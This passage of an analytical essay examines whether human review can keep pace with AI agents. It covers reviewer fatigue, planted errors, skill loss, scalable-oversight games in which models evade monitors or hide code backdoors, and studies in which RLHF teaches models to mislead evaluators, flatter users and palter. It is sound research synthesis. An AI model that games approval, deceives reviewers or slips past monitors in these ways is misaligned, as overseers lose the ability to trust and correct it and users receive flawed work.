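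A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the people who reviewed every action, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. The rules automatically allowed little of the overreach. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach still reached them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the danger, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

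Eighteen actions are probably too few for much fatigue to build up, so Yan's result doesn't rule out a benefit over weeks of work. Some of the overreach was also mild. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport, for example. But the study shows that fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions about the ones that remain.

### Planting errors on purpose

Another remedy is to make bad outputs less rare by planting some. Airports already do this with software that projects a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test. Screeners who miss too many of the fake items have to take extra training.

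Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection of the real targets without noticeably increasing false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

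The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for both a T and an O, planting mostly Ts helped them find Ts much more than it helped them find Os. Planting commands that delete files may therefore help developers spot deletions but not commands that send passwords to a stranger.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases among the scans did no better than having two people read each scan.

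Planted errors are probably more valuable for measuring checking. How much a run of clean checks guarantees depends on the reviewer's catch rate, and planted errors are one of the few ways to estimate it. Anthropic's study in effect tested each of 1,053 people with one planted error. An employer needs many more to assess an individual. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 bad cases and 100 good ones would estimate a reviewer's $d'$ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is enough to distinguish a strong reviewer from a weak one, but not to detect a small decline month to month.

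Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of supporting them. Reviewers who expect to be punished for misses would have a reason to reject anything doubtful, which would raise the catch rate without making them better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

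### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can also lose the skill of checking, which a night's rest won't restore as it can a tired reviewer's attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people the unusual cases, but doing the routine work kept them able to handle those cases. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who reviews code all day but no longer writes any may gradually lose the knowledge that made her a good reviewer.

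Some evidence from medicine suggests that people may lose skill when they rely on AI. Gan and Gan discuss a study of how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance for other procedures, the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared periods before and after the change, so differences in patients or effort could explain part of the fall. There is also evidence that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Nobody has yet shown a comparable long-term decline in people who review the work of AI agents.

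Gan and Gan built a model of how an organisation might let this happen while acting sensibly. A reviewer gets information from her own skill and from an automated checker, and the two add up:

$$d'^2 = 0.25 + K + G.$$

Here $K$ is the contribution of her training and practice, $G$ is the checker's contribution, and 0.25 is what an untrained person would manage. Practice is expensive because the work is done slowly by hand. The better the checker, the less extra human skill improves the result, so the organisation pays for less practice. With the false-rejection rate fixed at 5%, the model gives the following catch rates.

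| Automated checker | Skill kept ($K$) | Catch rate with checker | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ($G = 2.25$) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium ($G = 6.25$) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong ($G = 16$) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest automated checker does best on ordinary days but worst when the checker fails. Its managers anticipate the loss of human skill and bear all the harm from missed errors, but failures are too rare to justify the expense of keeping everyone in practice. An organisation that bears only part of the harm would keep even less skill. These results depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, so they illustrate a mechanism and don't predict what any real company would do. They would also change if automated checkers made human expertise more useful, as some tools do.

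Retraining reviewers after the checker has failed comes too late for the decisions they must make in the meantime. Suppose skill fades by 10% in each period without practice, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To have the minimum skill $K$ at the fourth decision, reviewers must start with $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.37, times that minimum. Until the training takes effect, reviewers can catch more errors by rejecting more outputs. In the model, reviewers with the least skill catch 21.5% of errors when they reject 5% of good outputs, and 50.6% when they reject 20%. Rejecting that many good outputs may be acceptable for a few days if the work can wait.

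Some industries require regular practice. To keep an active licence, an operator at an American nuclear reactor must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. One who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job, and all operators take an annual test. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A software company could similarly have its reviewers check some changes without AI help and could test the reviewers on planted errors.

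Testing whether people have kept their skills matters as much as having them practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, because it had seen an increase in handling errors. Three years later, a government audit found that the agency could not determine how often pilots did so and had no process for ensuring that they could still fly well by hand.

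## Whether checking can keep pace with output and capability

Regular practice can keep a reviewer's skills from fading, but it doesn't give her more time. AI agents can produce more of the outputs she already knows how to check, and her employer could keep up by hiring more reviewers with similar skills. But agents can also produce outputs that take longer to judge or require knowledge she doesn't have, and hiring may not help with those.

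### More work than anyone can read

The volume of AI output has grown fastest at the AI companies. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, had said in June that coding was no longer the bottleneck, as Richmond (2026) reports in *Anthropic Technical Expert*. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, because an agent may write more than the job needs, but a reviewer still has to read the extra lines.

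Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The study is Anthropic's own, and its figures don't describe a typical office because the company has reorganised its work around AI far more than most.

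Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a model of why checking falls behind. Every task $i$ has a cost to automate, $c_A$, and a cost to verify, $c_H$:

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K_C}, \qquad c_H(i) = w\,\frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}.$$

Tasks are ranked from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. $K_C$ is the computing power and knowledge available to agents, $w$ is the price of an expert's time, $S_{nm}$ is the expert's experience, and $t_{fb}$ is how long a mistake takes to show. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment may take years to show, and somebody is liable for it in the meantime. Companies give a task to agents if the cost of automating it, $c_A$, is below $w$, and people can afford to check it if the cost of checking, $c_H$, is below some budget $B$.

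More computing power ($K_C$) lowers the cost of automating tasks but not the cost of checking them. Suppose people can afford to check 40% of all tasks, and these are also the easiest tasks to automate. When agents can do 30% of tasks, people can check all of the agents' work. If $K_C$ doubles, agents can do 60% of tasks and people can check two thirds of that work. Once agents can do every task, people can check only 40% of the work.

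The share falls in this example because agents take over the easily checked tasks first. If ease of checking were unrelated to ease of automation, people could check 40% of the agents' work at every stage. But tasks that are easier to check do seem to be easier to automate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents do especially well at software because programs can test the output and errors surface quickly. In law, where agents struggle more, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work.

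Catalini and colleagues also expect people to become worse at checking, because agents take over the junior work that gives people experience. If that loss reduced the checkable tasks from 40% to 30% of the total, people could check only half of the agents' work at the second stage instead of two thirds. Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, which fits the prediction but is only one company's experience. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model. The budget $B$ could also change, since a company that had to pay for all the harm its agents did would presumably spend more on checking them.

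### Fewer errors per item, more errors in total

These formulas put a price on checking each kind of task, but they don't count the hours that reviewers have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from those hours. If an institution receives $V$ submissions a month that each take $L$ hours to review, its reviewers can do the job properly only if

$$V \times L \le C,$$

where $C$ is the reviewer time available. Naito is mainly concerned with patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which anyone can send work to. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI.

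When the load grows by a fixed percentage each year, adding reviewers delays overload surprisingly little. At 30% growth, doubling an otherwise fixed staff delays it by $\ln 2/\ln 1.3$, or about 2.6 years. Cutting the growth rate to 15% would nearly double the time left before overload. The inequality is a hypothesis about institutions, and Naito hasn't calibrated it. The evidence that $V$ is growing is much better than the evidence about $L$.

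More accurate AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Naito imagines a review agency that gets three times as many applications because of AI but, thanks to better screening, makes mistakes half as often. If the agency used to wrongly approve 2% of 1,000 applications and now wrongly approves 1% of 3,000, harmful approvals rise from 20 to 30, even though each decision is more reliable. The public might still be better off if the additional applications include many useful products. That argument is weaker where a single harmful approval could outweigh all the benefits.

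Careful checking also becomes more expensive as AI becomes more accurate. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human–AI contracting paradox, summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Even a reviewer who isn't tired has less reason to check carefully when doing so hardly ever changes the result.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version, and a simple case shows how it works. Suppose the AI makes an error with probability $p$, a careful check catches it with probability $q$, and the effort of checking is worth $k$ to the reviewer. Her employer sees only whether the final output is correct and pays her a bonus $b$ if it is. Checking raises her chance of the bonus by $pq$, so it is worth her while only if

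$$b \ge \frac{k}{pq}.$$

If $k$ is $1 and $q$ is 80%, the bonus has to be $12.50 per correct output when the AI errs 10% of the time, $125 when it errs 1% of the time, and $1,250 when it errs 0.1% of the time. She would collect it for nearly every output, including those she never opened.

The result depends on how the employer pays. If he plants errors in 5% of the outputs and rewards the checker for each one she finds, a reward of $25 is enough to make checking worthwhile, however accurate the AI is. This costs him about $1 per output. It works only if she can't distinguish the planted errors from real ones.

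Paying for the checks may still not make sense. If the AI errs once in 1,000 outputs, catching each real error costs about $1,250. That is too much for mistakes that cost less to repair, but not for one that could destroy the customer database. Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

### Longer tasks and longer checks

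Difficulty is harder to measure than volume, but the length of the tasks that AI can complete gives a rough idea. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

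Suppose checking a task takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. A 27-hour task then takes 2.7 hours to check. At the current pace, horizons grow about tenfold a year ($2^{12/3.6}$). The table compares that pace with the older one.

| | Task, doubling every 3.6 months | Check | Task, doubling every 7 months | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 2.7 hours |
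| One year later | 270 hours | 27 hours | 89 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Two years later | 2,700 hours | 270 hours | 290 hours | 29 hours |

At the faster pace, a check that fits into a morning today would take most of a working week after one year and almost seven weeks after two.

The example assumes that checking takes a tenth as long as the task, however long the task is. At the ratio implied by Leike's figures for reviewing machine learning papers, a 270-hour task would take little more than three hours to check, but such reviews aren't reliable enough for high stakes. The ratio could also rise with task length, because a reviewer has to check that the parts fit together, and a project with ten parts has 45 pairs that might conflict. A model also fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its horizon, so a reviewer who reads every attempt in full, including the failed ones, would spend an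 average of 54 hours per success instead of 27.

A bigger problem with the example is that METR's longest horizons come from tasks with checkable answers. If a program can check the answer, a person may hardly need to read the work. Progress looks slower where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Outputs that are both very long and hard to judge may therefore arrive later than the table suggests.

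Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than METR's tasks. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if internal horizons grew at METR's pace, they would reach the same lengths about 18 months later. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations predict, which would make the delay longer.

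The pace could also increase if AI speeds up AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the rate of progress at Anthropic. That finding is hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to interpret it.

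### When the overseer is less capable

A reviewer with a month to spare may still be less capable than the system whose work she is checking. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied such gaps by having language models play four games. In each, a "Guard" acts as the overseer and a "Houdini" tries to get past it:

- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers and the Guard has to pick the true one.
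- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a working program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. A Guard with a score of $E_G$ beats a Houdini with a score of $E_H$ with probability

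$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Players with equal scores each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Each model has one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini, because the two roles take different skills. Engels and colleagues compared both scores with the model's general ability, as measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They treat skill at a game as flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once further ability no longer helps.

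"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses fitted lines to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the system people want to use. Every link has to hold, so three links that each hold 80% of the time would all hold only 51% of the time. For a system 400 general Elo points above the first overseer, with the best number of links for each game, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Estimated success rates fall further for stronger systems.

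All the overseers were AI models, and nobody knows where a human reviewer would fall on the Elo scale. People might do much better at Backdoor Code, because many of the flaws that fooled the Guards would have been obvious to a person. The Houdinis were also following instructions to deceive, so the games are a poor guide to honest systems that make mistakes.

The games differed in which side gained from greater ability. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Houdinis were hardly any better at beating a given overseer. If the same were true with human judges, those judges might cope with much more capable debaters than today's. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did win more often, but mainly because more of the flaws they planted worked, not because they hid them better. As the gap in general ability widens, some kinds of oversight therefore get harder faster than others, and people have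 some choice about which kind to use.

### Checking results instead of steps

Defenders of checking can reply that a reviewer doesn't have to follow 270 hours of work to judge the result. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish auditing after the fact from monitoring an agent in real time and from steering it. If auditing the result is enough, the length of the work matters much less. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of checking depends on how soon a mistake shows, not on how long the task took. For example, people can rely on the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without reading it.

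Checking only the finished work is a strong approach when a quick and reliable test of the result exists. Otherwise, it can take more of the reviewer's time than checking each stage. Suppose a 270-hour project has ten equal stages, and at each stage the agent has a 10% chance of making a mistake that spoils everything after it. Only about 35% of finished projects will be sound. A reviewer who spends 27 hours on each finished project will need about 77 hours, on average, to find one she can approve. If she instead spends 2.7 hours checking each stage and has the agent redo the bad ones, she will need about 30 hours on average. This assumes she notices every mistake and can recognise one as easily halfway through as at the end.

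Checking only an agent's results can also miss harm it did while producing them. For example, an agent might write a correct invoice program but delete its colleagues' code branches in the process. Someone still has to check irreversible steps before the agent takes them, or make sure that it can't take them.

### Letting checks set the pace

A company can choose to use only work that it has checked. If its reviewers can approve 100 changes a week, it can limit releases to that number, however many changes its agents write. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports that Catalini advises companies to automate only as fast as they can trust the results. Institutions that accept outside work can limit submissions. Naito notes that in 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Companies have more control than these institutions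 because they decide how much work their own agents do.

Requiring a person to check every output limits productivity to what reviewers can approve. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a full-time reviewer can approve the work of at most ten people. If AI agents could do the work of a hundred, her employer would forgo most of that output.

Catalini and colleagues propose a less strict rule that allows some unchecked work but limits the harm it could do. Let $L_a$ be the amount of work agents do, $s_v$ the share that people can verify, and $\tau$ how well the agents' aims match their users', from 0 to 1. The rule is

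$$L_a \le \frac{\overline{X}}{(1-\tau)(1-s_v)},$$

where $\overline{X}$ is the amount of unchecked, misdirected work that the company is willing to accept. If it accepts 50 hours a month and can verify half of the work, it may run its agents for 1,000 hours at a $\tau$ of 0.9 and for 10,000 hours at 0.99. If it assumes nothing about the agents' aims and sets $\tau$ to 0, the limit is 100 hours. The permitted amount thus depends heavily on a number that people can't learn by checking outputs alone, at least if the system might be dishonest. Only a company that verifies everything can ignore it.

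Competition makes any such limit hard to keep. A company that releases unchecked work gets the revenue, while its customers and the public bear much of any resulting harm. The company can therefore profit from releases that do more harm than good, and it may take business from a more careful rival. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies pay for that harm. Such rules would help most when someone can trace the damage to a company that can afford to pay for it.

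Human checking can set the pace at which AI outputs are used, as long as somebody enforces that limit. This works well when the volume of output grows, since the worst outcome is a long queue, but much less well when outputs become harder to judge. If nobody at a company can tell whether an output is good, waiting for a proper check means never using it, and the company will be tempted to accept a less demanding check.

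### How organisations oversee more than anyone can read

No chief executive reads everything her company produces. If every manager has ten direct reports, there are 10,000 employees four levels below her, and she relies on specialists, summaries and audits to learn what they are doing. People have long overseen work on this scale, so being unable to read all of an AI system's output doesn't by itself make oversight impossible.

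The comparison supports a mixture of methods more than it supports checking. A chief executive doesn't judge most of the outputs she is responsible for. She relies on people because she knows something about their training, past record and reasons to be honest, and because they can lose their jobs or go to prison if they deceive her. In a company of people, the capacity to check also tends to grow with the amount of work, because each new employee can review what others do. But when agents multiply the code per engineer by 45, the number of engineers who can read it stays the same. The company could use AI reviewers, but it would need some assurance that they don't share the blind spots of the agents they review.

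Organisations don't always cope well with less time per item. Naito cites research on American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Counting completed reviews alone would not have revealed the problem.

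## Errors that pass the check, singly and in sum

Rejection rates can be as misleading as counts of completed reviews. When people reject less and less of an AI agent's work, the agent may be making fewer errors, or it may be making errors that its reviewers don't notice. Training the agent on people's approval can have both effects at once.

### Fewer rejections, worse approved work

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs for a reviewer who never rejects good work. A hundred contain visible flaws, such as wrong invoice totals, and she catches 90 of them. Another hundred contain hidden flaws, such as obscure security holes, and she catches 10. Training the agent on her verdicts then removes the visible flaws. Of the 100 outputs that had them, 50 are now sound and 50 have hidden flaws instead.

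| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible flaws (caught) | 100 (90) | 0 |
| Hidden flaws (caught) | 100 (10) | 150 (15) |
| Outputs rejected | 100 (10%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Outputs approved | 900 | 985 |
| Flawed outputs among those approved | 100 (11.1%) | 135 (13.7%) |

The agent has improved and now produces 150 flawed outputs instead of 200, but 135 of them reach users, up from 100. The reviewer is as good as ever at spotting each kind of flaw, yet her overall catch rate has dropped from 50% to 10% because the agent no longer makes the flaws she was good at spotting. The likelihood ratio of her approval has fallen from 2 to about 1.1, so her approval now carries almost no information about whether an output is sound.

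This can happen without anyone intending it, because reviewers approve an output whether its flaw is gone or they just can't see it. Selecting among agents without training them has the same effect. A company that tries ten agents and keeps the one with the fewest rejections is selecting partly for good work and partly for errors its reviewers miss.

The result depends on how many visible flaws the training hides instead of fixing. If it had fixed all 100, only 9.1% of the approved outputs would be flawed, a smaller share than before. The share rises only if the training hides more than about 22 of the 100. The example shows that training for approval can make approved work worse, but only experiments can show whether this happens in practice.

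### A direct test

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first systematic test with human judges. They used 7-billion-parameter language models, which are small by current standards. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote short programs to solve set problems.

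Having people rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the questions, they used reward models, which learn from human ratings to predict what people will approve of. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

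People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged the answers to questions could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. The 10 who judged the programs were students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
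|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. False acceptances rose by 24.1 points on questions with the first training signal and by 18.3 points on programs. The evaluators weren't trying less hard, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote slightly more tests.

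After training, the model's errors were harder to see. Its arguments no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other, as they sometimes had before, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Its programs had fewer of the obvious slips that reviewers look for first and were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

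Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Those models got better at the tasks, and false acceptances rose much less. Human approval rose slightly or fell, partly because this training didn't reward persuasive arguments. The comparison suggests that the harm came from the gap between approval and correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

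### How far the test can be trusted

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the earlier study's code. They found that the training software cut the passages so short that, by another language model's estimate, about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. They also found that the reward models were not given the passages. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to get more reward.

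The researchers then reran the training on questions with general chatbot ratings, this time using a newer model, giving it the full passages, and letting it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had ended at about 50% after the original training. The rerun had no human evaluators, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors people would have accepted. When the researchers cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

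*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the researchers who ran the study. They point out that common training software also cuts long inputs. They had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. That situation is realistic, but their paper presented the set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction.

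The programming result holds up better, though it comes from only ten evaluators. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that, when the training signal contains little information about what is correct, a model can learn to convince people without learning to be right. When the signal does contain that information, as in the rerun and in the training on true correctness, the same kind of training mostly improves the work. Which situation an organisation faces depends on how well its raters can judge the task.

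### When raters reward the wrong answer

Later research gives a clearer idea of when approval and truth come apart. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with what a user believes even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. Let $r$ be the reward an answer earns and $\beta$ the strength of the training. In an idealised model of RLHF, the odds that the trained model agrees with a user's mistake are

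$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over answers that agree with the mistake, and $m_0$ is the same average over answers that don't.

Suppose a model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, and $\beta$ is 2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the model then agrees about 65% of the time. If corrections score one point more instead, it agrees only about 3% of the time. The same training can therefore reduce a fault or worsen it, depending on which answers raters prefer. Average scores don't always predict which will happen, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many corrections that score slightly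 better on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For 30–40% of these questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected them. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they chose from more answers, the selected answer was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. A company that looked only at the overall average might see an improvement and miss the questions where the model had got worse.

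One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires a detector that reliably recognises such agreement during training. Its proponents acknowledge that any practical detector will make mistakes, and that training against it may teach the model to exploit those mistakes. The penalty would then create new hidden flaws.

The effect can be very large when the person giving approval can't see the flaw. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant in 1,200 simulated situations where the customer could see only the price of each product, and measured how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted. Such claims rose from 20.9% before RLHF to 84.5% after it when the assistant had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had information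 that the feature was missing. Satisfaction rose too, and more than 80% of responses received the top rating.

After training, the model seemed less inclined to report the truth, rather than less able to identify it. It also used more *paltering*, which means misleading with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The estimated harm each instance did to customers' choices nearly doubled. A reviewer who checked every sentence of such an answer for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

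The shopping task is an extreme case, because the training rewarded immediate satisfaction and the customers had no way to check. Paltering rose by almost 58 percentage points in that task, compared with about 8 in a broader set of 2,400 situations with 100 kinds of assistant. The models were also small. Still, many people who ask an AI system for advice are like the customers, because they ask about things they don't know.

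An organisation may not notice that its approval signal has deteriorated. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This shows that a rater's explanation is weak evidence that she had a good reason for her choice, though it doesn't prove that the original choices were wrong.

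Wu also deliberately reversed some of the ratings used to train reward models. Reversing 10% of them reduced the standard accuracy measure by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversals did far more damage when they affected the closest comparisons, where people are also most likely to be unsure. Reversing half of the ratings at random left no information in them, and choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses was then no better than choosing at random. The scores of the chosen responses still kept rising as the number of responses to choose from increased, so anyone who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

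### Research that convinces its reviewers

Errors matter most when the outputs are evidence that an AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does much of the research needed to make the next one safe. The research feeds into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers release the system, and it helps to assess its successor. The paper assumes that the agents are honest and examines how the assessment could still be badly wrong.

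The argument starts from the claim that safety research contains many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Researchers can't give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to measure substitutes, such as its answers to honesty tests or signals from inside the network, and judge from these how it would behave elsewhere. If people overrate some kind of evidence, the error affects both the feedback that trains the agents and the same people's review of what the agents produce.

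Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval pushes an agent's work further towards pleasing them. As with the invoices and security holes, this optimisation pressure will concentrate the remaining errors among those that people miss. The experiments on questions and programs support this for cases where the training signal is poor, which is what "hard to supervise" implies.

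Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and the model being examined could recognize the test from the name. A reviewer who has learned from experience where people make mistakes may not think to check file names. This premise seems weaker than the previous one, because unfamiliar mistakes can also be obvious, like many of the planted flaws in the Backdoor Code game. Unfamiliar errors are dangerous mainly if training has already removed the obvious ones.

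Human reviewers may be unable to follow some arguments at all. An agent could rely on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns it found in more data than anyone could read. If the only sound solution depended on such an argument, a reviewer who rejected every argument she couldn't follow would lose it. Bowkis and colleagues say only that aligning superhuman systems may require such arguments, and nobody knows how often it would.

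### Sound pieces, unsound total

The last premise would hold even if a reviewer judged every single paper perfectly. Suppose a new system is in fact dangerous, and three lines of evidence each have a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that it is safe. If they go wrong independently, the chance that all three mislead is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all of them misleading. Let $s$ be the chance of the shared flaw, $r$ the chance that a line of evidence misleads without it, and $k$ the number of lines. Then

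$$P(\text{all mislead}) = s + (1-s)\,r^k.$$

For each line to mislead 10% of the time overall, $r$ has to be about 5.3%. The chance that all three mislead is then just over 5%, about 50 times as high as under independence. Further evidence of the same kind hardly helps. With ten lines that share the flaw, the chance that all of them mislead is still 5%, compared with one in ten billion if they were independent.

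This makes a large difference to the final estimate. Suppose the initial odds that the system is safe are 9 to 1, and that a safe system would always pass. Three favourable results would raise the odds to 9,000 to 1 if the evidence were independent, but only to about 180 to 1 with the shared flaw. Each paper could be correct, including its stated 10% chance of being misleading, and the mistake would arise only when somebody multiplied the numbers as if the results were independent.

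Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Shared assumptions like this can lead to the same errors across papers. The agents may also be copies of a single model, with the same training data and weaknesses, and the people who review their work share biases too. If agents start to design the measures they use to judge safety research, a flaw in one measure will affect every later project that tries to improve its score on it.

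Comparing papers two at a time may miss such connections. If someone tosses two coins and records whether each lands heads and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. A group of papers can be connected in the same way, so that a reviewer who compares every pair finds nothing. The connections can also change. If several papers' conclusions depend on AI systems lacking some ability, and a new system gains it, those conclusions would fail together.

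One remedy is to base the assessment on a few decisive results that a person can study closely. But if an agent picks them out of thousands, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues think it may help to use the methods that safety-case engineers have for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These methods work only for dependencies that somebody has thought of.

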